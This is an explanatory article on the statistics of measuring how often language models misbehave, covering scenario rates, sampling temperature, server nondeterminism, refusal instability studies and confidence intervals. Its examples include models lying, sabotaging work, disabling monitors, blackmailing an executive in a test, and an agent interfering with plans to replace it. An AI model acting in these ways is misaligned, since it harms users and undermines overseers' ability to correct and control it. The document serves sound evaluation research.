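# Test-retest reliability and sampling variance in measuring AI behavior rates

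## Propensity as a probability

AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers test language models for unwanted behavior, such as lying to a user, sabotaging work or disabling a monitor. The tester puts the model in a situation and records what happens. The outcome depends partly on chance, so the same model in the same situation may misbehave on one attempt and not on the next. Its tendency to misbehave is therefore a probability, which testers have to estimate from repeated attempts.

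### Runs, scenarios and rates

Chance enters through the way a language model produces text. From all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is, and adds it to the text. This repeats for every token, so a 300-token reply takes 300 draws, and an early draw affects all later probabilities. If the model can also run commands or send emails, the draws determine which actions it takes, and the results are added to the text. The same starting point can therefore lead to a vast number of outcomes.

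A *run* is one full response, or one full sequence of actions by a model working as an agent. A *scenario* is the fixed starting point of a run, including the prompt, tools, files and simulated environment. *Propensity* is how likely a model is to show a behavior under stated conditions. For a single scenario x, propensity is the *scenario rate* p(x), the probability that one run in x shows the behavior. Some papers call this the elicitation probability. Testers can't observe p(x) directly, but one who sees the behavior in k of n runs can estimate it as k/n. The estimate varies from one set of n runs to another.

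Claims about a model usually reach beyond one scenario. The *average rate* is the mean of the scenario rates over a stated set or population of scenarios. For a set of m scenarios,

average rate = [p(x₁) + p(x₂) + … + p(xₘ)] / m,

and for a larger population it is the expected value of p(x) when someone draws x at random from that population. The average hides a good deal. A model with a rate of 10% in each of ten scenarios has an average rate of 10%, and so does a model that misbehaves every time in one scenario and never in the other nine. The second model has a specific trigger that its developer could look for. The first has a diffuse tendency, and a user could meet it anywhere.

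A small number of runs can give misleading results even when testers are careful. Suppose a model's true scenario rate is 10% and a tester makes five runs. Each run has a 90% chance of not showing the behavior, so the chance that none of the five shows it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If two testers make five runs each, the chance that only one of them sees the behavior is 2 × 0.59 × 0.41, or about 48%. In that case, one can honestly report that the model misbehaves in this scenario and the other that it does not. The tester who sees the behavior will also overestimate its rate, because five runs can only yield multiples of 20%. The most likely positive result, one run in five, is twice the true rate.

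### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes capability, which is what a subject can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a post drafted in 2024, borrows an example from the evaluation group Apollo Research. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, was capable of producing harmful content but had a low propensity to do so. It usually refused such requests politely, but complied once a user had "jailbroken" it with a prompt that got around its safety training.

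Capability and propensity call for different evidence. One run in which a model breaks into a test server shows that it can, even if it fails in forty-nine others. An estimate of propensity has to count all fifty runs, and the forty-nine failures are most of the evidence. Capability testers also use better prompts, more tools and repeated tries, because they are looking for an upper limit. These methods distort a measurement of propensity because they change the conditions under which the rate is measured. A tester who rewrites a scenario until the behavior appears learns that the behavior is possible, but not much about how often it would occur without the rewriting.

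Capability and propensity are hard to separate in practice. A model that never disables its monitor may have no tendency to do so, or it may be unable to find the configuration file, and the measured rate is zero either way. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* sketches observed performance as the product of one factor for capability and another for everything else. It points out that a more knowledgeable model will make more true statements even if its tendency to assert what it believes is false hasn't changed, so a rising truthfulness score is weak evidence of greater honesty. The post also limits propensity to what a model does and excludes its motivation, so a 10% rate of deception describes the model's outputs, whatever produces them.

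### Testing the same subject twice

Psychologists usually check whether a measurement is stable by its test-retest reliability, which is how closely the results agree when they measure the same subject again under the same conditions. Researchers give a group of people the same test twice, often some weeks apart, and correlate the two sets of scores. Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, gives the usual thresholds: about 0.7 is the minimum acceptable correlation, above 0.8 is good, and above 0.9 is excellent. The Big Five Inventory-2, a good personality questionnaire, reaches 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks, according to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025).

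The correlation equals the reliability coefficient (the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between subjects) only if the trait did not change between sittings and the errors in the two sittings are unrelated. In Groh's simulation, when people's true levels at the two sittings correlated at only 0.8, the estimate for a test with a true reliability of 0.9 was about 0.18 too low. Related errors can instead raise the estimate, as when someone remembers their first answers and repeats them, making a poor test look consistent.

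Memory is a considerable problem when testing human subjects. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, 51.4% of the participants had seen at least one of the puzzles before. They averaged 2.36 correct answers out of three, compared with 1.48 for the rest. Some of that gap may reflect the kind of people who tend to encounter such puzzles. But nearly everyone who had seen a particular puzzle before solved it, which suggests that exposure itself raised scores.

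The theory behind these methods defines a subject's *true score* as the average over endless repetitions of the same test under identical circumstances. Nobody can test a person this way, because people learn, tire and remember. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, who set out the classical version of the theory in 1968, got around this with a thought experiment by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he favors the United Nations, washes his brain, and repeats the process many times. Mr. Brown's true score is the share of his answers that are favorable. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* calls the spread of scores that one person would produce over such repetitions the person's *propensity distribution*. *Rejoinder*, a contribution to a recent exchange among psychometricians, concedes that this construction remains hypothetical for human beings.

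Repeated, independent measurements are easy to make with a language model. The tester opens a new session and supplies the same text, and the model starts from the same state with no trace of its earlier answers. A thousand runs are then a thousand independent draws from the model's propensity distribution. If the grader scores each run as 1 when the behavior appears and 0 when it does not, what psychologists call the true score is exactly the scenario rate p(x).

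Lord and Novick's caveat that a true score depends on the testing conditions also applies to AI models. Ellis (2021), in *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities*, recalls their example of a person who has one true score in good lighting, another in bad lighting, and a third if the lighting varies at random. For a model, the first two correspond to rates in particular scenarios and the third to an average rate across scenarios. A model's propensity to deceive is therefore defined only under stated conditions, and two testers who disagree may have measured it under different ones. Ellis adds that it matters what a repetition would hold fixed. If an examiner draws 40 questions a year from a pool of 1,000 and wants to know how a student would do on the whole pool, the luck of the draw is part of the error, but it is not if the examiner always uses the same 40. Anyone who reports a rate from a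 handful of scenarios likewise has to choose whether a repetition would reuse those scenarios or draw new ones.

Each run must start with nothing carried over from earlier runs. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises testers to reach models through a programming interface, because chat websites may carry memory or custom instructions from one session to the next. Lin also warns that the tester's own software may store a reply and return it when the same prompt is repeated. A tester who missed this would record perfect consistency when the model had run only once. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), several models answered repeated questionnaires in Chinese and English, with memory and carry-over disabled "where supported". Other testers should probably include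 the same qualification.

Even with a clean reset, retesting a model measures something different from retesting a person. A person's mood and fatigue vary between sittings; for a model, Lin lists the counterparts as random sampling, small differences in computer arithmetic and unannounced updates by the provider. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) used the classic method of retesting after an interval for its human control group, but had each model fill in the questionnaire many times in one unchanged environment. This design measures the spread of one model's answers, which a two-sitting study cannot do for an individual person, but it does not measure change over time. A thousand runs in one afternoon give a precise estimate of p(x) for that afternoon, but the provider may have changed the model by the next month.

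### A repeatable number can still be the wrong one

Reliability is whether a measurement repeats, and validity is whether it measures what matters outside the test. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. A thermometer whose readings jump about at random can't be usefully accurate either, so validity requires reliability and is limited by it. *From Prompts to Constructs* shows that a test's correlation with any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so a test with reliability 0.40 can correlate at most 0.63 even with a criterion measured without error.

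More runs make a measured rate more reliable but not more valid. A test might give a model a strong reason to blackmail an executive, put the incriminating emails in its inbox and close off every other way to reach its goal. If 300 of 1,000 runs end in blackmail, and roughly 300 of the next 1,000 do too, the rate is repeatable. It may still have little bearing on how the model handles office email, where situations like this hardly ever arise, and the model may respond to signs that the setting is artificial.

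A score can be stable on one version of a test but change sharply when the wording changes slightly. Lin reports an older result in which GPT-4 answered 97.5% of a set of puzzles about another person's beliefs correctly when an object was *in* a box and 0% when it was *on* the box. Repeating only the first version would not have revealed the problem. To test validity, researchers have to compare scores with evidence from outside the test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality, and checked their reliability by rewording the items and prompts. It then assessed what psychologists call ecological validity by comparing each model's test score with its behavior in realistic tasks.

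### Propensity as a position on a scale

A rate measured in one scenario describes only that scenario, so predicting behavior in a new one requires an extra assumption. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. The paper objects that the usual aggregate rates depend on which situations a benchmark contains, and that they mix propensity with capability whenever the situations differ in difficulty. It instead models a propensity as a latent position θ on a scale, which the tester infers from many answers. For risk aversion, the scale runs from −3 (reckless) to +3 (extremely cautious).

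Educational testing has long treated ability this way, with the chance of a correct answer rising steadily as ability rises. Propensities often behave differently, because an excess can do as much harm as a deficiency. Each test item therefore gets an "ideal band" from a lower limit b₁ to an upper limit b₂, and the chance of success is

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The parameter a sets how steep the edges of the band are, and A scales the result to peak at 1 in the middle. A further adjustment steepens the edges of narrow bands to keep the chance of success near one half at either limit.

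One of their items offers a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average payout, and the item's band runs from −3 to 1. With a basic steepness of 1, the adjusted formula gives a 100% chance of success for a subject at −1, about 54% for a subject at 1, and about 4% for a very cautious subject at 3, who will nearly always take the $10.

A scenario rate of 10% is the frequency of a behavior in one scenario. θ implies a different frequency for each item, depending on where that item's band lies, so it is not itself a frequency. If the model holds, a tester can estimate an AI system's θ from quick multiple-choice questions and predict its performance in situations that nobody has tested.

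The evidence so far is encouraging but modest. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used instructions to push twelve models to seven levels of each of four propensities. In most cases, the estimated positions correlated with the instructed levels at 0.9 or more. They then predicted which questions models would get right on six existing benchmarks, scoring the predictions on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding propensities to capabilities raised the score by 0.019 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen, and by a statistically negligible 0.0015 on new questions from familiar benchmarks. The tester must also infer θ from a finite set of answers, which sometimes barely constrain it. One fit gave −13.68, plus or minus 393, on a scale that runs from −3 to 3.

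For many safety questions the band adds little. Less sabotage is always better, for example, so no lower limit is needed and the formula reduces to the one-sided curve used in ability testing. Where the band does matter, its limits have so far been set by language models. Romero and colleagues, who extended the approach to 28 propensities, had one model write items for intended bands and another judge the bands without seeing the intended ones. The judge matched both limits exactly on 30.5% of the 8,374 items and came within one level on both limits on 83.2%. The scale has only seven levels, so an error of one level can change a predicted success rate considerably.

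## Why repeated runs of the same prompt differ

Two runs of the same scenario can differ because software draws the tokens at random, because simulated users and tools respond differently, and because servers do not always compute exactly the same probabilities for the same text. A small difference early in a run can change the rest of the run.

### Random draws and temperature

Before each draw, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z. The software converts these scores into probabilities using the temperature T:

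P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(z_V/T)],

where V is the size of the vocabulary. A token's probability is therefore proportional to exp(z/T). At T = 1 the draws follow the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the likeliest tokens even more, and higher temperatures even out the chances.

When a model chooses between two tokens, sampling at temperature T raises their T = 1 odds to the power 1/T. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no", "yes" counts as misbehavior, and its probability at T = 1 is 10%. The odds of "yes" are then 1 to 9. At T = 0.5 they become 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. At T = 2 they become 1 to 3, or 25%. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score and the model never answers "yes". Lowering the temperature raises the probability of a behavior that is already more likely than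 not, so a 90% probability of "yes" would rise to 100% at T = 0.

Most behaviors depend on more than one choice, and their rates may not follow this pattern. Suppose an agent first picks one of three plans, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% at T = 1. Only the 40% plan gives it a chance to misbehave, and it does so 60% of the time when it picks that plan. It therefore misbehaves in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of runs. At T = 0, it always makes the most likely choice at both steps, so it misbehaves in every run.

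| Rate of misbehavior | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no choice | 0% | 1.2% | 10% | 25% |
| A plan, then an opportunity | 100% | 33% | 24% | 20% |

A response usually involves hundreds or thousands of token choices. At temperature 0, the software picks the most likely token each time, which doesn't always produce the most likely response, let alone the most typical behavior. A behavior's rate at one temperature doesn't determine its rate at another, so researchers have to run the model at each temperature they want to measure.

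Two other settings affect the draws. *Top-p* limits each draw to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.85, the model with a 10% chance of "yes" would never output it, because "no" alone reaches 90%. The *random seed* is the number from which the software generates its random draws. If nothing else changes, the same seed gives the same response. Fixing the seed makes a result easy to reproduce, but the result is still a single draw, and another seed might have given the opposite response.

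### How small differences grow

Each token affects all later ones, so the wording of repeated runs soon diverges. If a run has a 1% chance at each token of leaving the most common wording, only about 5% of runs (0.99³⁰⁰) will still match it after 300 tokens. Most of these departures don't matter, because differently worded replies can reach the same decision.

A single word can determine which file an agent opens first. Suppose an agent is looking for the cause of a failed job. In one run, it opens the error log and fixes the fault. In another, it opens the inbox and finds an email about plans to replace it with a newer model. Only the second run gives the agent a reason to interfere with those plans. After forty more steps, the two runs may have very little in common.

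Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency, reports that the same agent often got different results when given the same task under identical conditions. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is random. They ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

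error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance of individual answers from that average. The random share of the error is the variance divided by the total error.

The same split works for a behavior scored 1 when it occurs and 0 when it doesn't, with 0 as the desired result. If the behavior occurs at rate p in a scenario, bias² is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to p, so the random share is 1 − p. In the earlier comparison of two models with an average rate of 10%, the random share is 90% for the model with the diffuse tendency and zero for the model with the specific trigger.

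Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, using several versions of the split. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. On the programming problems, they recorded which software tests the model's code passed in each run. On all these tasks, the random share was higher where models reasoned longer or took more actions.

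Harder questions also tend to produce longer reasoning, which could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the runs of each question at the median length. The longer runs still had a clearly higher random share on both the science and programming tasks, although the two groups were about equally accurate. This makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that length causes the variation, because a model may reason longer in runs where it is already undecided. In the science test, each run also used a different set of worked examples before the question, so some of the variation came from changes to the prompt.

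Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, slightly reduced the random share for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that models with more room to reason are better at going back and correcting mistakes. In their view, random differences generally build up over a run unless something corrects them, and an agent acting in the real world often can't undo its actions. They did not test the mechanism directly.

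### Simulated users and tools

Many agent tests use a second language model to play the user or simulate tools such as a search engine or an email server. This second model's output is also sampled at random, so the tested model faces a somewhat different situation in each run.

Suppose a simulated customer objects to the first answer in 30% of runs. The tested model lies in 40% of the runs with an objection and 5% of those without one. Its scenario rate is

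0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 15.5%.

If the tester switches to a simulator that objects in 60% of runs, the rate rises to 26%, even though the tested model has not changed. The simulator's model version, instructions and temperature are therefore part of the scenario, and two laboratories with different simulators are measuring different rates.

If each run draws new replies from the simulator, the runs remain independent and k/n estimates the rate averaged over everything the simulator might do. A tester who saves one set of replies and reuses it measures the rate for those replies only. In the example, a saved conversation with an objection would give a rate of 40%, and one without would give 5%. Either rate can be useful, but neither is the 15.5% that new conversations would produce. A tester can find out how much the simulator affects the rate by fixing its first reply in several different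 ways and comparing the results.

Real tools also vary between runs. A website may change, or a service may time out. A tester can remove much of this variation by giving the agent stored copies of files and web pages, but this makes the test less realistic.

### Variation at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different text even at T = 0, where there are no random draws. Horace He explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025).

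Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step, so the order can slightly change its scores.

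The same prompt can get slightly different scores at different moments because the order in which the software adds numbers depends on how many requests the server is handling at once. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and for speed the software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. A common explanation is that the many processors on a chip finish in an unpredictable order, but Horace He shows that this isn't the main cause, since the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time.

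These differences are tiny, but they can still change the text at T = 0, where the software always picks the token with the highest score. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one is picked, and every later token is then generated from a different text. At T = 1, a shift of 0.001 in the score gap between two evenly matched tokens changes their probabilities by only about 0.025 percentage points.

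Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large Qwen3 model, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where 992 runs continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

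The company then replaced the relevant software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The change slowed the server. In a separate test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short responses took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some improvements. Developers have since built the method into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

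The 80 different texts in the experiment don't amount to 80 different behaviors, and both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. But the experiment still matters for anyone testing at T = 0. If the server is fully deterministic, 100 runs give the same result and are no more informative than one. If it isn't, the results vary with the traffic on the server. Runs sent all at once may be processed under similar traffic, in which case they are not independent and may miss variation that would appear at another time of day.

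### How often refusals change

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often these sources of variation change whether a model refuses or complies. He tested four fairly small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) on 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. He ran every request on each model at four temperatures, with five random seeds per temperature, for a total of 70,080 responses. An older Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, graded each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

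The table shows the share of requests for which the five runs at one temperature did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| T = 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

For Llama, the share rose from 5.1% at T = 0 to 23.6% at T = 1. The other models also changed their decisions more often at T = 1 than at T = 0, although Qwen 3 leveled off from T = 0.3. But full compliance across all the models was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature responses may have been too incoherent to help with the request, in which case the lower rate doesn't mean the models were safer.

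These percentages are not misbehavior rates. They count requests with at least one differing label, so they tend to rise with the number of runs. With two possible labels and a scenario rate of p, the chance that n runs do not all agree is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behavior occurs in 10% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 41% in five runs and 88% in twenty. Readers therefore can't directly compare percentages from studies with different numbers of runs. Across all twenty runs of each request, Larsen found at least one differing label in from 18.4% of requests (Gemma) to 27.7% (Qwen 3).

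Some label changes were between refusal and partial compliance, which can be hard to tell apart. Over all twenty runs, an average of 24.9% of requests had differing labels. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal.

Part of the variation at T = 0 also came from the grader. Larsen found that all five responses at T = 0 were identical character for character on 73.4% of requests for Llama and 17.6% for Qwen 2.5. The grader still gave different labels to identical responses on one of Llama's 643 such requests and nine of Qwen 2.5's 154. So at least nine of the 81 requests on which Qwen 2.5 seemed to change its decision at T = 0 were grading noise. The true number may be higher, because this check only works when all five responses match. The grader ran at its provider's default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

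Larsen's results for Qwen 2.5 also show that behavior varies much less than wording. At temperature 0, the text differed between runs on more than 80% of requests, but the behavior label differed on fewer than 10%.

Responses varied much more for some kinds of requests than for others. Larsen sorted the requests into categories by keyword. A request counted as unstable if its most common label appeared in fewer than 16 of its 20 runs. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The models may have learned a clear rule for self-harm but not for copyright. If so, a test's overall stability depends heavily on how many borderline requests it contains.

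Larsen also measured how often a single run matched the majority label of all five. For Llama, it did so on 98.7% of requests at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1, though these figures are somewhat inflated because the single run was one of the five. He recommends one run at T = 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. These numbers of runs may be enough to find a model's usual response, but not to estimate a rate. A request that gets compliance in two of five runs has the majority label "refusal", even though anyone who can repeat the request will soon get an answer.

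A stable model isn't necessarily a safe one. Gemma had the fewest changes but the lowest refusal rate, at 78.5%, while Qwen 3 refused in 92.5% of responses but was among the least stable. The models Larsen tested are small by current standards, and he leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way.

### Stress testing with repeated prompts

Larsen ran many requests a few times per setting. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used fewer prompts and ran each up to 100 times. The name comes from engineering, where testers expose components to heat or vibration to make faults appear sooner. Broadwater applies stress by repeating prompts and varying the sampling temperature.

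Broadwater took about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark based on company policies and government regulations, with five prompts in each of 18 risk categories. He tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B in two ways:

- The shallow test imitated common benchmark practice, with three runs per prompt at T = 0. Each response scored 1, 0.5 or 0.
- The deep test used 100 runs per prompt at T = 0, 50 at T = 0.5 and 20 at T = 0.8. It counted a response as a failure if it was harmful, did not clearly refuse a harmful request, or was incoherent.

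GPT-OSS and Gemma scored almost the same on the shallow test, at 0.989 and 0.978, but in the deep test at T = 0, GPT-OSS failed in 7.8% of runs and Gemma in 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can hide important differences between models.

Repetition alone can't explain this gap. Running the same prompts 100 times instead of three makes the average more precise but doesn't change its expected value. Under the shallow test's scoring, Gemma's results in Broadwater's breakdown of the deep test would earn about 0.88, because it refused or answered safely in 80.5% of runs and failed to refuse clearly in 14.1%, which earns half credit. GPT-OSS would score about 0.92. Both are well below the shallow scores, and the difference is too large to be chance variation from three runs per prompt. Something else probably differed between the tests, such as the grading.

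*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter account of the same project, also weakens the claim that three runs made the models look alike. It reports that three of the models failed in roughly 7% to 11% of the shallow runs and the fourth in 31.9%, so large differences were already visible with three runs. The paper gives the number of prompts as about 225, although five prompts in each of 18 categories make 90.

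The ratio between the models' failure rates also depends on what counts as a failure. Incoherent text made up 6.1 percentage points of GPT-OSS's 7.8% failure rate. If only harmful responses count, Gemma's rate is 5.4% and GPT-OSS's is 1.3%, so the ratio rises from 2.5 to more than 4.

Repeated runs reveal which prompts fail occasionally. If a prompt fails in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 6% in three runs and 87% in 100. In Broadwater's results, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the deep test for every model. Some of that drop would occur with any model that sometimes fails, because more runs give more chances to see a failure. Developers can still use the finding to identify which prompts need attention.

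Raising the temperature has no consistent effect on how safe a model is. In a preliminary test on Gemma 3N, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at T = 0 to 7.6% at T = 1. In the main test, GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at T = 0 to about 3% at T = 0.8, while the rates of the other three models changed little. Most of GPT-OSS's failures at T = 0 were incoherent text, so its rate may have fallen because it produced less of this text at higher temperatures.

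Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) varied temperature on a larger scale in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, testing 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages, with ten runs of each prompt and temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3. They report that higher temperatures generally went with more unsafe responses within a model family, but DeepSeek's four configurations all had unsafe-response rates between 2.9% and 3.0%.

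### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to get a more precise measurement, even if random draws cause most of the variation. Lowering the temperature changes the behavior that the tester set out to measure, and it may not reduce the uncertainty at all.

Miller gives the example of a test of true-or-false questions, each of which the model answers with a single token. At T = 1, the model's chance of answering correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12. At T = 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so a 51% chance of answering correctly becomes 100% and a 49% chance becomes 0%. Half the questions then score 1 and half score 0, which triples the variance between questions to 1/4.

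At T = 0, the random variation within each question disappears, but the total variance for a single run of each question is still 1/4, the same as at T = 1. The total at T = 1 is the sum of an average variance of 1/6 within questions and a variance of 1/12 between them. More runs at T = 1 reduce the part within questions. With ten runs of each question, it falls to 1/60 and the total to 1/10. At T = 0, more runs don't help, and only more questions can reduce the uncertainty about the model's performance on questions of this kind.

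Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score. In Miller's second example, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly across questions from 1/3 to 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4 and increases the variance between questions about fivefold.

For unwanted behavior, this shift can be much more serious. Suppose a model makes a single yes-or-no choice in each of many scenarios, and its chance of misbehaving ranges evenly from 0% to 20%. Its average rate at T = 1 is 10%. At T = 0 it always makes the likelier choice, so it never misbehaves, and the measured rate is zero on every run. A tester who lowered the temperature to reduce variation between runs would therefore miss the behavior.

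T = 0 is the right setting if the model will run at T = 0 in actual use. If a bank runs a model at T = 0 to sort customer complaints, a test at T = 1 would measure behavior that the bank's customers will never encounter. Miller objects to changing the temperature solely to reduce noise, but makes an exception for testers who want to study the model at the new temperature.

Even at T = 0, one run per scenario may not be enough. The bank's server may not be deterministic, so some scenarios can still have rates between 0% and 100%. Customers will also phrase their complaints in many ways, and at T = 0 a small change in wording can reverse the model's decision. The tester therefore needs a wide range of realistic complaints more than repeated runs of a few complaints. If the model will run at several temperatures, the tester has to measure its rate at each one.

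Testers can choose the temperature only if the provider allows it. Zhang and colleagues varied it on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, including a reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast, so at least some reasoning models have allowed it. They planned four settings per model, but the Claude family contributed only five configurations, so at least one Claude model ran at fewer than four. A tester can check a newer model's documentation to see whether it accepts the setting, and can compare a batch of responses at a low and a high temperature to see whether the setting has any effect.

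## Intervals and sample sizes for one scenario

Once a tester has fixed a scenario and a temperature, n independent runs produce one number: the count k of runs that showed the behavior. If the scenario rate is p, the chance of each possible count follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = n! / [k!(n − k)!] · pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The standard error of the estimate k/n, meaning its standard deviation, is √[p(1 − p)/n]. For a rate of 30% and 100 runs, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

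A confidence interval is a range of rates calculated from the count. With repeated measurements, 95% intervals would contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

### The textbook interval

The formula in most introductory textbooks is

k/n ± 1.96 · √[(k/n)(1 − k/n)/n].

The normal-approximation interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the observed rate k/n approximately follows a normal distribution when n is large. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. For 30 occurrences in 100 runs, the interval is 21.0% to 39.0%, close to the results of better methods.

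The formula fails near 0% and 100%. One occurrence in 100 runs gives an interval from −1.0% to 3.0%, although a rate can't be negative. Zero occurrences give an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 100 runs can't rule the behavior out. If the true rate is 1% and many testers make 100 runs each, about 37% of them will see no occurrences and get an interval that misses the true rate. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

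In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the textbook 95% interval on simulated data, for which they knew the true rates. They drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100). Even with 100 data points, the interval captured the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

The *bootstrap*, a popular alternative, also fell short. It randomly resamples the observed results thousands of times and uses the spread of the resampled averages as the interval. If the behavior never occurred in the observed runs, it never occurs in the resampled ones either, so the interval again has zero width.

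The 92.5% figure is an average over true rates from 0 to 1, most of them far from either end, so it understates the problem for rare behaviors. Bowyer and his co-authors accept that the textbook formula works with thousands of data points but decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe. The better methods are just as easy to use and no worse with large samples.

### Wilson, exact and Jeffreys intervals

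The *Wilson interval* contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed k/n. It calculates the standard error from p itself, whereas the textbook formula calculates it from k/n. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives the limits

[k/n + z²/2n ± z√((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The extra terms pull the center of the interval toward 50% and keep its width above zero when k = 0.

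The *exact interval*, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count of k or lower would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which a count of k or higher would have the same chance. The interval captures the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Because counts are whole numbers, the share is usually above 95%, and the interval is wider than necessary.

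The *Jeffreys interval* is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate is before any runs, and updates it with the data. The Jeffreys prior is the beta distribution Beta(½, ½), which puts some extra weight on rates near 0 and 1. After k occurrences in n runs, the updated distribution is Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), and the interval covers its middle 95%. When k = 0, statisticians usually set the lower limit to zero.

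| Occurrences in 100 runs | Textbook | Wilson | Exact | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 2.5% |
| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.1% to 4.6% |
| 3 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 8.5% | 0.9% to 7.8% |
| 30 | 21.0% to 39.0% | 21.9% to 39.6% | 21.2% to 40.0% | 21.7% to 39.4% |

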